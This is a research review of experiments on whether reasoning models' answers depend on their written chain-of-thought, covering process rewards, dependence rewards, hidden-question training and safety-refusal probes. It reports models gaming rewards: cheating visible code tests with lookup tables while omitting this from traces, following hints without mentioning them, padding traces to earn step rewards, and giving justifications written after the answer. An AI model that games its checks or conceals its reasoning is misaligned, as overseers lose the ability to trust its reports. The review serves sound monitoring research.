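*Let's Verify Step by Step* found that scorers trained on feedback about each step were clearly better at picking a correct solution from many samples than scorers trained on final outcomes. This result concerns choosing among finished solutions, so it doesn't show how training with step rewards would affect the model that writes them.

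### More right answers, but not always better steps

Palandye and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and changed only the reward between runs.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |

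The process reward raised accuracy by 10 points. According to the paper's summary, it also led to more valid steps, but in the detailed results the process-only model produced fewer. It wrote long traces that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Those results come from only 45 questions, so the difference between 22% and 40% is 10 traces versus 18 and could be due to chance.

The process reward for matching calculations also included a reward for getting the answer right, because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer. It also gave partial credit on questions that the small model couldn't yet solve, whereas an outcome reward gives nothing if every sample fails.

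Process rewards don't always help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tests several ways of splitting traces into steps and scoring them, including a language-model judge and checks on intermediate values. None worked for any of the three model sizes on either kind of problem.

How often an outcome reward credits bad steps depends on the task and on what one counts. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B. An outcome reward would give every step in a solution the same reward or penalty, but 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

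*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) judged whole solutions to MATH-500 problems and found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. Such answers were common when models had to predict which of two responses people would prefer. With only two options, a model can easily pick the right one through bad reasoning, so an outcome reward does much less to favour sound reasoning.

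Mang and colleagues tested more directly whether a model had access to its answer without reasoning. In solutions by a Qwen3-4B model trained with an outcome reward, they found what they call Miracle Steps, where the right result appears abruptly after steps that don't lead to it. They then made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for those whose solutions reached the right answer but had other flaws.

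The researchers suspect that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining. However, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a rough idea of an answer's size could be enough for one of 64 guesses to be right. The researchers' manual review also found only 21 Miracle Steps.

Training with the rubric reward reduced Miracle Steps by 71%. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The model may have either stopped jumping to remembered answers or learned to write a proper derivation around them. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues, a reward model that reads only the text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification added afterwards.

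### Steps supported by documents

In 2026, two groups introduced methods named FaithRL that reward grounded reasoning steps, meaning steps supported by the documents supplied with the question. Both groups call these steps faithful, but a grounded step need not influence the answer.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) filters the ordinary GRPO update by whether each step is grounded. If a response scores above its group's average, only its grounded steps receive the positive advantage, and if it scores below, only its ungrounded steps receive the negative advantage. The filter can be partial, but the strict version worked best.

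The theory's easy task, which a model gets right 90% of the time whatever it writes, shows what this does. A right response has an advantage of +0.33 and a wrong one −3:

grounded step: 0.9 × 0.33 = +0.3 on average

ungrounded step: 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 on average

Plain GRPO gives both kinds of step an average of zero. The filter therefore trains the model to write grounded steps even when they don't affect the answer.

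FaithRL training raised the share of grounded steps in Qwen2.5-7B from 51.4% to 82.5%, while plain GRPO did not meaningfully improve it. Averaged over three benchmarks, FaithRL gave 82.4% right answers and GRPO 82.8%, but wrong answers fell from 14.4% with GRPO to 7.3% with FaithRL because the model declined to answer more often. Most of that fall probably came from a separate change to the outcome reward, which penalized wrong answers more than declining. That change alone reduced wrong answers to 8.8%, and the step filter alone reduced them to 12.0%.

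*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence separately in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A sentence earns +1 if it is grounded and the answer is right, and −1 otherwise. In a distilled R1 model, the share of ungrounded sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in traces with right answers about news articles. Plain GRPO made the same model's answers better grounded but its reasoning less grounded.

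The step reward also encouraged models to game it by writing sentences that were correct but added nothing. Nie and colleagues responded by penalizing sentences that closely resemble an earlier one. The first repetition earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second 0.6, and the fifth nothing. Removing the penalty lowered the distilled model's share of grounded answers only slightly, from 79.8% to 77.9%. The penalty also applies only to repetition, so a model could still earn the full reward for a new but irrelevant fact.

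*GRACE* (2026) found a similar conflict between accuracy and grounding. Rewarding only task performance improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's task results but lowered its grounding score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a process reward for grounding improved both, and it did the same for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

None of these three comparisons shows whether training changed how much the trace influences the answer. Nie and colleagues removed steps to find the ones most relevant to an answer, but they did so to choose which steps to check for grounding.

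### Reasoning that agrees with the answer

Rewards could also target agreement between the reasoning trace and the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that answer questions about images. A second model judged whether the reasoning's conclusion matched the answer. The researchers state that this measures consistency but does not fully test what caused the answer. A model that decides first and then writes a matching trace would still pass this check.

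When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with GRPO on counting and spatial questions and rewarded only for the right answer in the right format, its accuracy rose but its consistency generally fell. Adding true and false captions and planted reasoning to 40% of the spatial and counting examples made the model better at resisting false captions, but didn't stop the decline in consistency. Results also varied greatly between repeated runs, sometimes more than between training sets.

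Some of their other tests do bear on whether the reasoning influences the answer. In five existing models, all trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model, they replaced the reasoning with a sentence that contained no information. Across five benchmarks, this lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 comparisons, raised it in 12 and left it unchanged in one. The largest loss was 2.3 points and the largest gain was 6.2. The models were less certain of their answers without the reasoning, but they hardly needed it to answer correctly.

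The researchers also began the models' reasoning with a false statement about the image. This pushed the probability of the right option close to zero in two of the five models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker. These two followed reasoning they didn't need, as the image-rating models did before training. SpaceR was harder to mislead. In one example, its trace repeated the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture, but its answer correctly placed them at the bottom right. A consistency score counts this as a failure, even though the model got the answer right by ignoring its trace.

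In a further experiment, Zhao, Shah and colleagues rewarded a right answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. This kept reasoning and answers aligned, but the models relied more on misleading text. When the researchers combined this reward with the added captions and planted reasoning, training became unstable, and the models often learned to copy captions in general because copying a true one easily produced a right answer and matching reasoning.

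One test image showed carrot sticks, with a caption that called them celery. The model trained with both changes repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The model trained without the consistency reward described orange sticks and answered "carrot sticks". The consistency reward may have made answers depend more on text, but the text here was a caption in the question, so the example doesn't show that answers depended more on the reasoning trace.

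### Reasoning in hidden states

Some experimental models reason through a series of vectors, called latent states, instead of written steps. These states are convenient for causal tests because a researcher can read or replace them directly, without inventing a plausible wrong sentence.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared two ways of training latent states in GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters. Both use supervised training, not reinforcement learning. Outcome supervision trains the model only to predict the final answer. Trajectory supervision starts from a written solution and replaces its steps with latent states one at a time until all the steps are latent. During this process, the model learns to predict the written steps that remain.

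| Training | School mathematics | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 18.7% | 78.6% |
| Latent states, outcome supervision | 18.3% | 78.6% |
| Latent states, trajectory supervision | 31.2% | 97.4% |
| Written steps | 43.1% | 80.8% |

With outcome supervision, latent states gave no advantage over training the model to answer directly. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of direct-answer control for written reasoning. A newer model with 1 billion parameters scored similarly with latent states (33.8%) and direct answers (33.0%). In GPT-2, most of the training signal reached the first latent state and very little reached the other five.

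Written reasoning doesn't have quite the same problem under GRPO, whose signal doesn't weaken with distance from the answer.

Trajectory supervision scored 12.5 points higher than direct answers in mathematics, which suggests that the model used its latent states. Part of the gain may have come from the extra practice with written steps, which also trains the rest of the network. Gradually replacing steps wasn't enough by itself, since the same schedule reached only 18.7% without step supervision.

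Chen and colleagues also required a decoder to reconstruct the written step from each latent state. This raised accuracy to 34.9% when combined with trajectory supervision, but left it at 18.2% with outcome supervision. They conclude that making a step recoverable from a state doesn't guarantee that the model uses the state. Similarly, a process reward could make written steps correct without making the model use them. Chen and colleagues' evidence is imperfect, though, because a separate decoder recovered the steps poorly from the outcome-trained states, which may never have held the right information.

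Chen and colleagues relied on decoding, gradients and accuracy. Replacing a latent state with one from another problem would be a stronger test of whether the answer depends on that state. Their paper cites earlier causal tests in which latent states often turned out to be shortcuts.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that trains matched models with outcome and process rewards and then uses early answering or edits to measure how much their answers depend on their traces. The existing studies measured other properties, or tested influence only in part:

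| Study | What it measured in the reasoning | Evidence about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Correct steps | None |
| Palandye and colleagues | Correct steps and valid traces | None |
| Mang and colleagues | Sound derivations | Answers without a trace |
| Gui and colleagues | Grounded steps | None |
| Nie and colleagues | Grounded steps | Removal of steps, to choose which to check |
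| Zhao, Shah and colleagues | Agreement with the answer | Empty and planted reasoning |
| Chen and colleagues | Information in latent states | Comparison with direct answers |

A process reward could indirectly increase the influence of a model's reasoning on its answers. Wang, Alazali and Zhong's arithmetic networks stopped following their traces when too many steps were wrong, so a reward that removes wrong steps might keep a model relying on its trace. But it might also reduce the steps' average influence by filling traces with correct steps that don't affect the answer, as Nie and colleagues observed.

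Researchers could compare these rewards by training copies of one model on the same questions, one with an outcome reward, one with a process reward and one with a mixture of the two. The process reward should leave out the final calculation, so that it doesn't also reward the answer. Another copy should learn to answer directly, to show which tasks the network can learn without written reasoning. The tasks should include some that it can learn this way and some on which written reasoning clearly helps. Researchers could train each version several times to distinguish the effect of the reward from ordinary variation between runs.

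The researchers would then measure CIR and plant the same kinds of error in every model's traces, using all the questions and not just those each model gets right. Some tests should let the model continue after the error, and others should make it answer at once. They should also add a control from *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) and run the tests both with and without the line that states the answer at the end of many traces. A model may simply copy that line, so a process reward may favour steps that agree with the stated answer over steps that help to produce it.

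## Experiments that reward an answer's dependence on the reasoning

Process rewards improve the steps of a reasoning trace whether or not the answer depends on them. A few groups have tried to train that dependence directly. Some add a dependence score to the outcome reward, some make it harder for the network to answer straight from the question, and some reward a trace only for how much it improves on the answer given without one. Several of these methods raised measured dependence, but it is less clear that the models then reasoned more, because an answer can depend on a trace that did not help the model find it.

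### Adding a dependence score

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with either CIR or SR, their two scores for a trace, added to the ordinary reward:

reward = outcome reward + β × CIR

reward = outcome reward + α × SR

Forcing an answer after every token would be too slow during training, so for the CIR reward they cut each trace at every tenth of its length and averaged the resulting shifts in probability. A weight of 1.0 gave the best trade-off for both scores. With that weight, four invented traces would earn these rewards:

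| Trace | Probability of the final answer at each tenth | CIR | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, likely from the start | 0.90 four times, then 0.95 | 0.003 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right answer, worked out gradually | 0.10 three times, 0.50 three times, then 0.95 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Right answer, stated only in the last line | 0.10 nine times, then 0.95 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Arbitrary wrong number, stated only in the last line | 0 nine times, then 0.95 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |

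The decorative trace gets almost no extra reward, as intended. But a trace that withholds the answer until its last line gets more reward than one that works towards the answer gradually.

GRPO can magnify such differences. If four correct responses receive rewards of 1.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.56, the last has an advantage of +1.73. With an outcome reward, a single correct response grouped with three wrong ones would have the same advantage. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the dependence score alone determines which traces training reinforces.

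Training on either CIR or SR raised that score and generally raised the other. Final accuracy matched that of the model trained on outcomes alone. Three more runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 gave the same final result, although the outcome-only model learned faster at first and was ahead at step 30. The CIR reward also raised both scores in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the grid task, the outcome reward alone had reduced traces to plans, but models trained with either extra reward wrote out intermediate grids.

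A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, since the second model would then need nothing else. Yu and colleagues therefore computed a stricter SR after deleting both the stated answer and any paraphrase of the question from the trace. This stricter score also rose, so copying does not explain the whole gain.

Neither reward reliably helped on tasks where the starting model almost always failed, because a dependence score contains no information about how to solve the task. Expert examples had raised both CIR and accuracy, but the dependence rewards raised only CIR. This suggests that the model came to rely on written reasoning for answers it could have learned to give without it.

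On a question it can't solve, a model can earn a high CIR by ending with an arbitrary number, because the score is based on whatever answer the model gave. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) tested a related choice on a task of locating objects in images. Rewarding traces for making the model's own answer probable lowered accuracy by 0.6 points after 500 steps, compared with the basic reward. Using the reference answer instead raised it by 1.4 points.

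Two traces that Yu and colleagues print seem worrying because the answers don't visibly follow from the written reasoning. In one, a model trained with the CIR reward has to find how many swaps would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It lists 39 numbers with no visible connection to the string, then answers 557, which is not among them. In the other, a model also trained with an extra reward converts a number to binary and counts the 1s. It writes a string with eight 1s but gives the total as 16. The true count is 17, so the model may have estimated the total directly from the number, though 16 is also a reasonable guess for any number of that size.

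Such cases can't fully explain the results. SR ignores the stated answer, so a reward that only taught models to announce answers late should not have raised SR. But Yu and colleagues evaluated their rewards mainly with the same scores they had trained the models to improve, and with a language model's ratings of the text. Planting errors in the trained models' traces would give independent evidence.

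### Hiding the question from the answer

A stricter approach is to remove the direct path. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, let a model read the question and write a short trace, then delete the question and have the same model answer from the trace. The term "Markovian" describes a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original, which writes its own trace:

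reward = ln P(right answer | trace) − ln P_frozen(right answer | frozen model's trace)

If the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 from its trace and the frozen model gives it 0.20, the reward is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39. The reward is zero if a vague trace leaves the probability at 0.20, and −1.39 if a trace lowers it to 0.05.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters this way. For comparison, they trained others with the same settings but left the question visible. They then damaged the traces by deleting tokens, changing characters or digits, or cutting off either end:

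| Task | Accuracy before training | Question hidden | Question visible | Extra loss from damage when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 points |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 points |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 points |

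Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a drop on MMLU. The method worked best on the addition task. Before training, the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time. It had almost never got such sums right before it learned to write out the steps.

The damage test is less convincing. A model that can't see the question can't use it to recover when the trace is damaged, so part of its greater sensitivity comes from the setup of the comparison. When only the digits were changed, the two kinds of model differed by just 0.5 points on average, so there is little sign that hiding the question made answers depend more on the written numbers. A fairer test would show the question again to the model trained without it and check whether its answers still followed an altered trace.

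Viteri and colleagues also found that traces from a trained Llama model helped other models predict the right answers, including the much older and weaker GPT-2. They take this as evidence that the traces contain reasoning in ordinary language and not a private code. The result is good evidence against a code, but a trace that simply states the answer in its last line would help GPT-2 just as well. They acknowledge that the model could decide on the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards, though they think the length limit and a penalty for drifting from the original model make this unlikely.

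FRODO, an earlier method that Paul and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the question visible. It uses two modules, and its training teaches a small model to change its answer when the trace changes. This directly trains the trace's influence on the answer, but it could also make a model more likely to follow a bad trace. Hiding the question doesn't directly reward following a bad trace.

### Weakening the direct path during updates

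An outcome reward can strengthen the direct path through the answer part of the gradient. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change the update. The model writes its responses with the question in view, and GRPO computes rewards and advantages as usual. The researchers then tried four ways of adjusting the network:

- Update mask: while computing the update, the answer tokens can't draw directly on the question.
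- Gradient mask: the computation stays normal, but training can't strengthen the links from question to answer.
- CoT Gradient: only the computation at the trace's tokens contributes to changes in the network's weights.
- FACT: the researchers disturb the network's representation of the question in the direction that most harms the training objective, and train the network to cope.

In all of these, the trace tokens can still draw on the question, so the network can work out an answer in its activations at those positions and pass it on, whatever words it writes there. Viteri and colleagues' method prevents this by keeping only the text of the trace.

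To measure the result, Jia and colleagues mainly use gradients. A token's gradient is the amount by which a small change in its representation would alter the model's loss on the answer:

question share = gradients on question tokens / gradients on all tokens

trace share = gradients on trace tokens / gradients on all tokens

If the gradients add up to 20 on the question, 50 on the trace and 30 on the answer, the question's share is 0.2 and the trace's is 0.5. The aim is a low share for the question and a high share for the trace. The trace's share can also rise because the trace gets longer, even if no part of it matters more. Another measure is how uncertain a separate model remains about the answer after reading only the trace.

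Jia and colleagues also tried removing the answer's access to the trace and measuring how much its probabilities changed, which is closer to measuring causal influence. They demoted this measure after comparing Qwen3-8B with a distilled R1 model on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and the distilled model's in 54.3%, yet removing the trace shifted the distilled model's answers more. They treat this as an error in the measure, but the measure may be correctly capturing the trace's influence on the answer, which is a different property from acknowledging the hint. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had also found distilled traces that influenced the answer without admitting the cue behind it.

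**Hinted arithmetic.** In the first experiment, Gemma 3 models with 1 billion parameters learned arithmetic from questions that included a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could reach 75% accuracy by copying it. With ordinary GRPO, the models increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. With each of the four changes, the models mentioned the guess in their traces much more often. CoT Gradient also clearly improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.

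This experiment includes a direct test of influence. The researchers changed the guess either in the question or in the trace, and measured how far each change moved the answer's probabilities:

score = (shift from the trace − shift from the question) / (shift from the trace + shift from the question)

Shifts of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of +0.5. With ordinary GRPO, the score became steadily more negative during training, so the answer depended more and more on the guess in the question. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the score stayed near or above zero. FACT helped less consistently. These results are some of the clearest evidence that a change in training can shift influence from the question to the trace, although they cover only a very small model and one kind of cue.

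**Buggy code.** Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs, and the reward depended only on tests that the model could see. All the models learned to cheat with a lookup table, a list of the visible test cases and their expected outputs. The 4-billion-parameter models ended up passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary GRPO, the lookup table almost never appeared in the traces, and the gradient mask didn't help. With the other three changes, it appeared much more often, most steadily with CoT Gradient.

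In the example Jia and colleagues print, those traces contain the finished lookup table, and the answer repeats it. Readers can see the cheating in the trace, which is valuable. But the trace is weak evidence of deliberation, because it has become a first draft of the answer.

**General mathematics.** The last experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary GRPO in accuracy. When the researchers added wrong hints at test time, both models followed them about equally often. Over the course of ordinary training, the model mentioned the hints it followed less and less often, while with CoT Gradient about 90% of such traces eventually contained the hint. The trace's share of the gradients also rose. These results mostly concern whether the model discloses hints, so the influence test from the arithmetic experiment would be more informative here.

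The methods differ greatly in how much memory they need. CoT Gradient and FACT work with the memory-saving way of computing attention that large training runs rely on. The two masks are incompatible with it, and their memory use grows with the square of the text's length, so Jia and colleagues could not run them on the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Paying only for improvement

Another approach is to compare the answer after a trace with the answer the model would give without one. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from Nvidia, apply this to ordinary text. The model reads the start of a document, writes a thought and then predicts the next token:

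reward = ln P(next token | text, thought) − ln P_lagged(next token | text)

The second term comes from a copy of the model that is not given the thought and moves 0.1% of the way towards the trained model after each update. If the thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.20 to 0.60, the reward is ln 3, or 1.10. If the copy already gives the token a probability of 0.60, the reward for the same thought is zero.

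As the theory predicts for rewards of this kind, the subtraction hardly affects which thoughts training favours. Each thought competes only with others for the same text, so the no-thought term cancels:

| Probability without a thought | Rewards for thoughts reaching 0.60 and 0.30 | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.10 and 0.41 | +0.69 and −0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 and −0.51 | +0.69 and −0.69 |

A thought that makes the prediction worse can therefore become more likely if the other thoughts in its group are even worse. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that these updates still raise the expected reward. Viteri and colleagues' frozen comparison also cancels, because they use the same frozen trace for the whole group.

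Two other features of RLP matter more. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so training hardly changes the thoughts when they all give nearly the same probability. It also updates the network only through the thought's tokens. In the theory's terms, it keeps the trace part of the gradient and drops the answer part, though direct answering may still change as a side effect.

RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After identical fine-tuning and RLVR, the RLP model still led by 42.5% to 39.9%. RLP's lead with a 12-billion-parameter model shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after the later training. Training with RLP on 170 million tokens took about as much computation as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion. These results measure accuracy; altering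 the thoughts would show how much the models' answers depend on them.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, dropped the subtraction and rewarded a trace with the log probability of the reference answer. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models to answer without a trace. On mathematics with short answers, their reward worked as well as a right-or-wrong reward or slightly better, and traces became shorter at first and then recovered. On long free-form answers, traces shrank and stayed very short, and the models did about as well as those trained to answer directly.

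The logarithm may be one reason. Suppose a trace raises an answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.90 half the time and lowers it to 0.001 the other half. The average probability rises to 0.45, but the average logarithm falls from −2.3 to −3.5. A reward based on the logarithm therefore favours omitting the trace, even though the trace raises the average probability.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues could keep the traces long by rewarding length or by penalising drift from the original model, but performance suffered. A trace that lowers performance still influences the answer, but makes it worse. Their result suggests that length is not a reliable sign of useful reasoning. Penalising length is also risky. In Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, tasks with longer traces tended to have a higher CIR (a correlation of 0.7), so a penalty on every token could remove reasoning that the answer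 needs along with idle text.

The baseline must also be unable to reason. Zhu and colleagues found reasoning in their no-think responses and attribute it partly to GRPO's advantages. A right answer to a question the model usually fails gets a larger advantage than a right answer to an easy question, and right answers to hard questions tend to contain more text that resembles reasoning. When the researchers shuffled the advantages within each group, a training step no longer moved the model towards its thinking mode. Hatamizadeh and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring one fixed token, so the model cannot write out any reasoning.

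### Rewarding steps whose removal changes the answer

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes Contrastive Step Reinforcement, a method that applies a reward to individual reasoning steps. It deletes a random step from the trace, then rewards the model if its answer changes and penalizes it if the answer stays the same.

Basu and Chakraborty's results don't show that their method works. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model on 200 GSM8K problems and report an average reward of −0.141 for their method and −0.343 for ordinary GRPO. The two methods reward different things, so the higher reward is not evidence of better answers or of answers that depend more on the reasoning. They acknowledge that dependence after training still needs to be measured.

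They give only one related figure, and it is discouraging. In a second version of the method, they measured how much removing a reasoning step changed the answer's probabilities, using a divergence that is zero when nothing changes. The divergence stayed at 0.0000035 through 50 training steps. They present a lower limit on the divergence as a guarantee that training preserves the reasoning, but they set the limit at −0.05, which could not have been broken because the divergence is never negative.

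### An answer settled early and stated late

Dependence rewards share a weakness in that a model can earn them without reasoning in its trace. It could work out the answer while reading the question, fill the trace with irrelevant text and write the answer in the last line. If it doesn't give that answer when someone cuts the trace short, its answer depends almost completely on the trace.

Reinforcement learning can produce this without any planning by the model, just by favouring traces that happen to score well. If an opening full of stray numbers makes the forced early answers worse, and the last line then states the correct answer, CIR is high and training makes such traces more common. The trace with 39 unexplained numbers has this form, although its answer was almost certainly wrong.

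The designs differ in how they would treat such a trace:

| Design | Effect on an answer settled early and stated late | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| CIR added to the reward | Rewards it more than gradual working | Ten forced answers per response, slower early learning |
| SR added to the reward | Gives it no extra reward unless the rest of the trace leads to the answer | Two queries to a second model per response |
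| Question hidden | Rewards it fully | 3.6 points of accuracy on average |
| CoT Gradient | Doesn't penalise it | Little extra computation, no loss of accuracy in mathematics |
| Improvement over no trace (RLP) | Pays nothing if the lagged copy can also answer | About 35 times the computation per token of text |
| Removal of random steps | Penalises it in long traces | Two extra passes through the network per example |

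SR comes closest to detecting the problem, because Yu and colleagues compute it after deleting the stated answer. They describe no such deletion for CIR, but it would be easy to add. Deleting the answer would not be enough for either measure if the model wrote a plausible derivation around an answer it already had. SR would still be high in that case.

RLP's comparison would also reveal when the model can answer without its written reasoning, as long as the lagged copy can still do so. If training made direct answers worse, the copy would slowly become worse too, and training would eventually reward reasoning for restoring an ability the model had lost. Comparing with a frozen copy of the original model would prevent that. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose a lagged copy because the model in training moves too far from a frozen one for the comparison to be useful.

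Removing random steps works against late answers in long traces. If only the last of ten lines matters, deleting a line at random changes the answer one time in ten. But a model could earn the full reward with a trace of one line that states the answer. Basu and Chakraborty's evaluation score handles this case better, because it also lowers the result when a single step is enough to recover the answer:

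score = share of steps whose removal changes the answer × (1 − share of steps that give the answer alone)

The ten-line trace scores 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, and the one-line trace scores zero. A ten-step calculation scores 0.9 if every step is necessary and only the last is enough on its own to give the answer. A model could still inflate its score by spreading the digits of a known answer over several lines.

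Jia and Mu used a better test, in which they planted an error in an early line of the trace and let the model continue from there. A model that had silently settled on its answer would return to it, but so would a model that repaired the error, so someone has to read the continuation to tell the two apart. The test needs one new continuation per edit, which is practical at a few checkpoints but would roughly double the compute needed to generate text if developers applied it to every response in training.

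Using the test as a reward would also undermine the test, since the easiest way to earn the reward is to follow planted errors. Zhao, Shah and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded agreement between reasoning and answer, and their models became easier to mislead. Developers could use the edits only for evaluation and apply dependence rewards only to questions the model can't answer without written reasoning. The rotation task from He and colleagues meets this condition when the series is long enough. For ordinary mathematics, developers could roughly identify such questions by training a copy of the model to answer directly and checking which ones it gets wrong.

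## Reports from developers and tests on safety decisions

Most of the experiments so far used small models and questions with checkable answers. Developers train commercial models on a far larger scale, and partly on decisions that no program can check, such as whether to refuse a request. A second model usually grades these decisions.

If the theory also holds for safety decisions, the reasoning trace should have little influence on whether a model refuses an openly harmful request, because the network can probably recognise the harm while reading the request. The trace should matter more when the harm is hidden and the model has to work it out.

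### Training a model to reason about rules

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, the method it used to make its o-series reasoning models follow its safety rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes four steps:

- OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
- It shows a model the relevant safety rules along with each request, collects traces that refer to the rules, and then removes the rules from the examples.
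- Supervised fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to recall the rules and reason about them without seeing them.
- Reinforcement learning then uses a reward from a second model that has access to the rules.

OpenAI calls this a combination of process and outcome supervision. The process part is evidently the fine-tuning, which trains on the traces themselves, and the reward in the last step probably depends only on the answer. If so, the fine-tuning favours traces that cite the rules whether or not the decision depends on those rules, while the reward favours such traces only when they lead to better decisions. The blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* raises a related worry, that a smarter model might treat the trace as another behaviour to optimise rather than as its thinking.

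In OpenAI's main example, the trace may well affect the answer. A user encodes a request by shifting every letter 13 places. In its trace, the o1 model decodes the message, finds a request for payment methods that the police can't track, goes through the rules and refuses. A model that couldn't decode the message in one pass would have to write out the decoded text before judging the request.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its use of a reasoning trace. Varying how much o1 reasons tests the effect of reasoning more directly, and according to the commentary *On Deliberative Alignment*, o1 did somewhat better with more computation. The extra reasoning must therefore have changed some decisions, although the result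 doesn't separate the effect of its content from that of its length.

Later methods differ in when the model makes the safety decision. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) keeps the deliberation but adds example cases to the rules, and applies reinforcement learning to safety reasoning that the model generates itself. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains the model to decide before it starts to reason. The resulting models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones better than models trained with two earlier methods, although they still refused some harmless requests. A developer can therefore make a model safer while moving the decision out of the reasoning trace.

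### How early the decision shows

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested when four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS) decide whether to refuse a request. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning trace to predict whether the model would ultimately refuse. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at the end of it, before the model had written anything.

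A classifier given only the first word of the trace predicted the decision little better than chance. A classifier given the whole request would be a stronger control, because a probe could predict many refusals just from how blatant the request is.

Recognising a harmful request is also different from deciding to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) uses a method that puts a medical model's internal states into words. While the model was reading, safety concerns appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared for 5 of the 14 at that stage, and for all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared but the model complied. The numbers are small, but they show why an early sign of concern is poor evidence that the model has already decided what to do.

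In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that the safety of a model's final response becomes easier to predict as its reasoning trace goes on. They studied models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. They cut each trace after every sentence, generated a new response from each cut, and trained a probe to predict whether the response would be safe. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses in a score out of 100, rose from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace. After 20 sentences, the probe could already predict the safety of responses that came up to 50 sentences later, though with lower accuracy.

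The two studies' results may differ because of how the models learned to reason. Chan and colleagues' models had no safety training after they learned to imitate R1, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues had found that distilled models start out less certain of their answers. But the studies also used different requests and scores, so the comparison is only suggestive.

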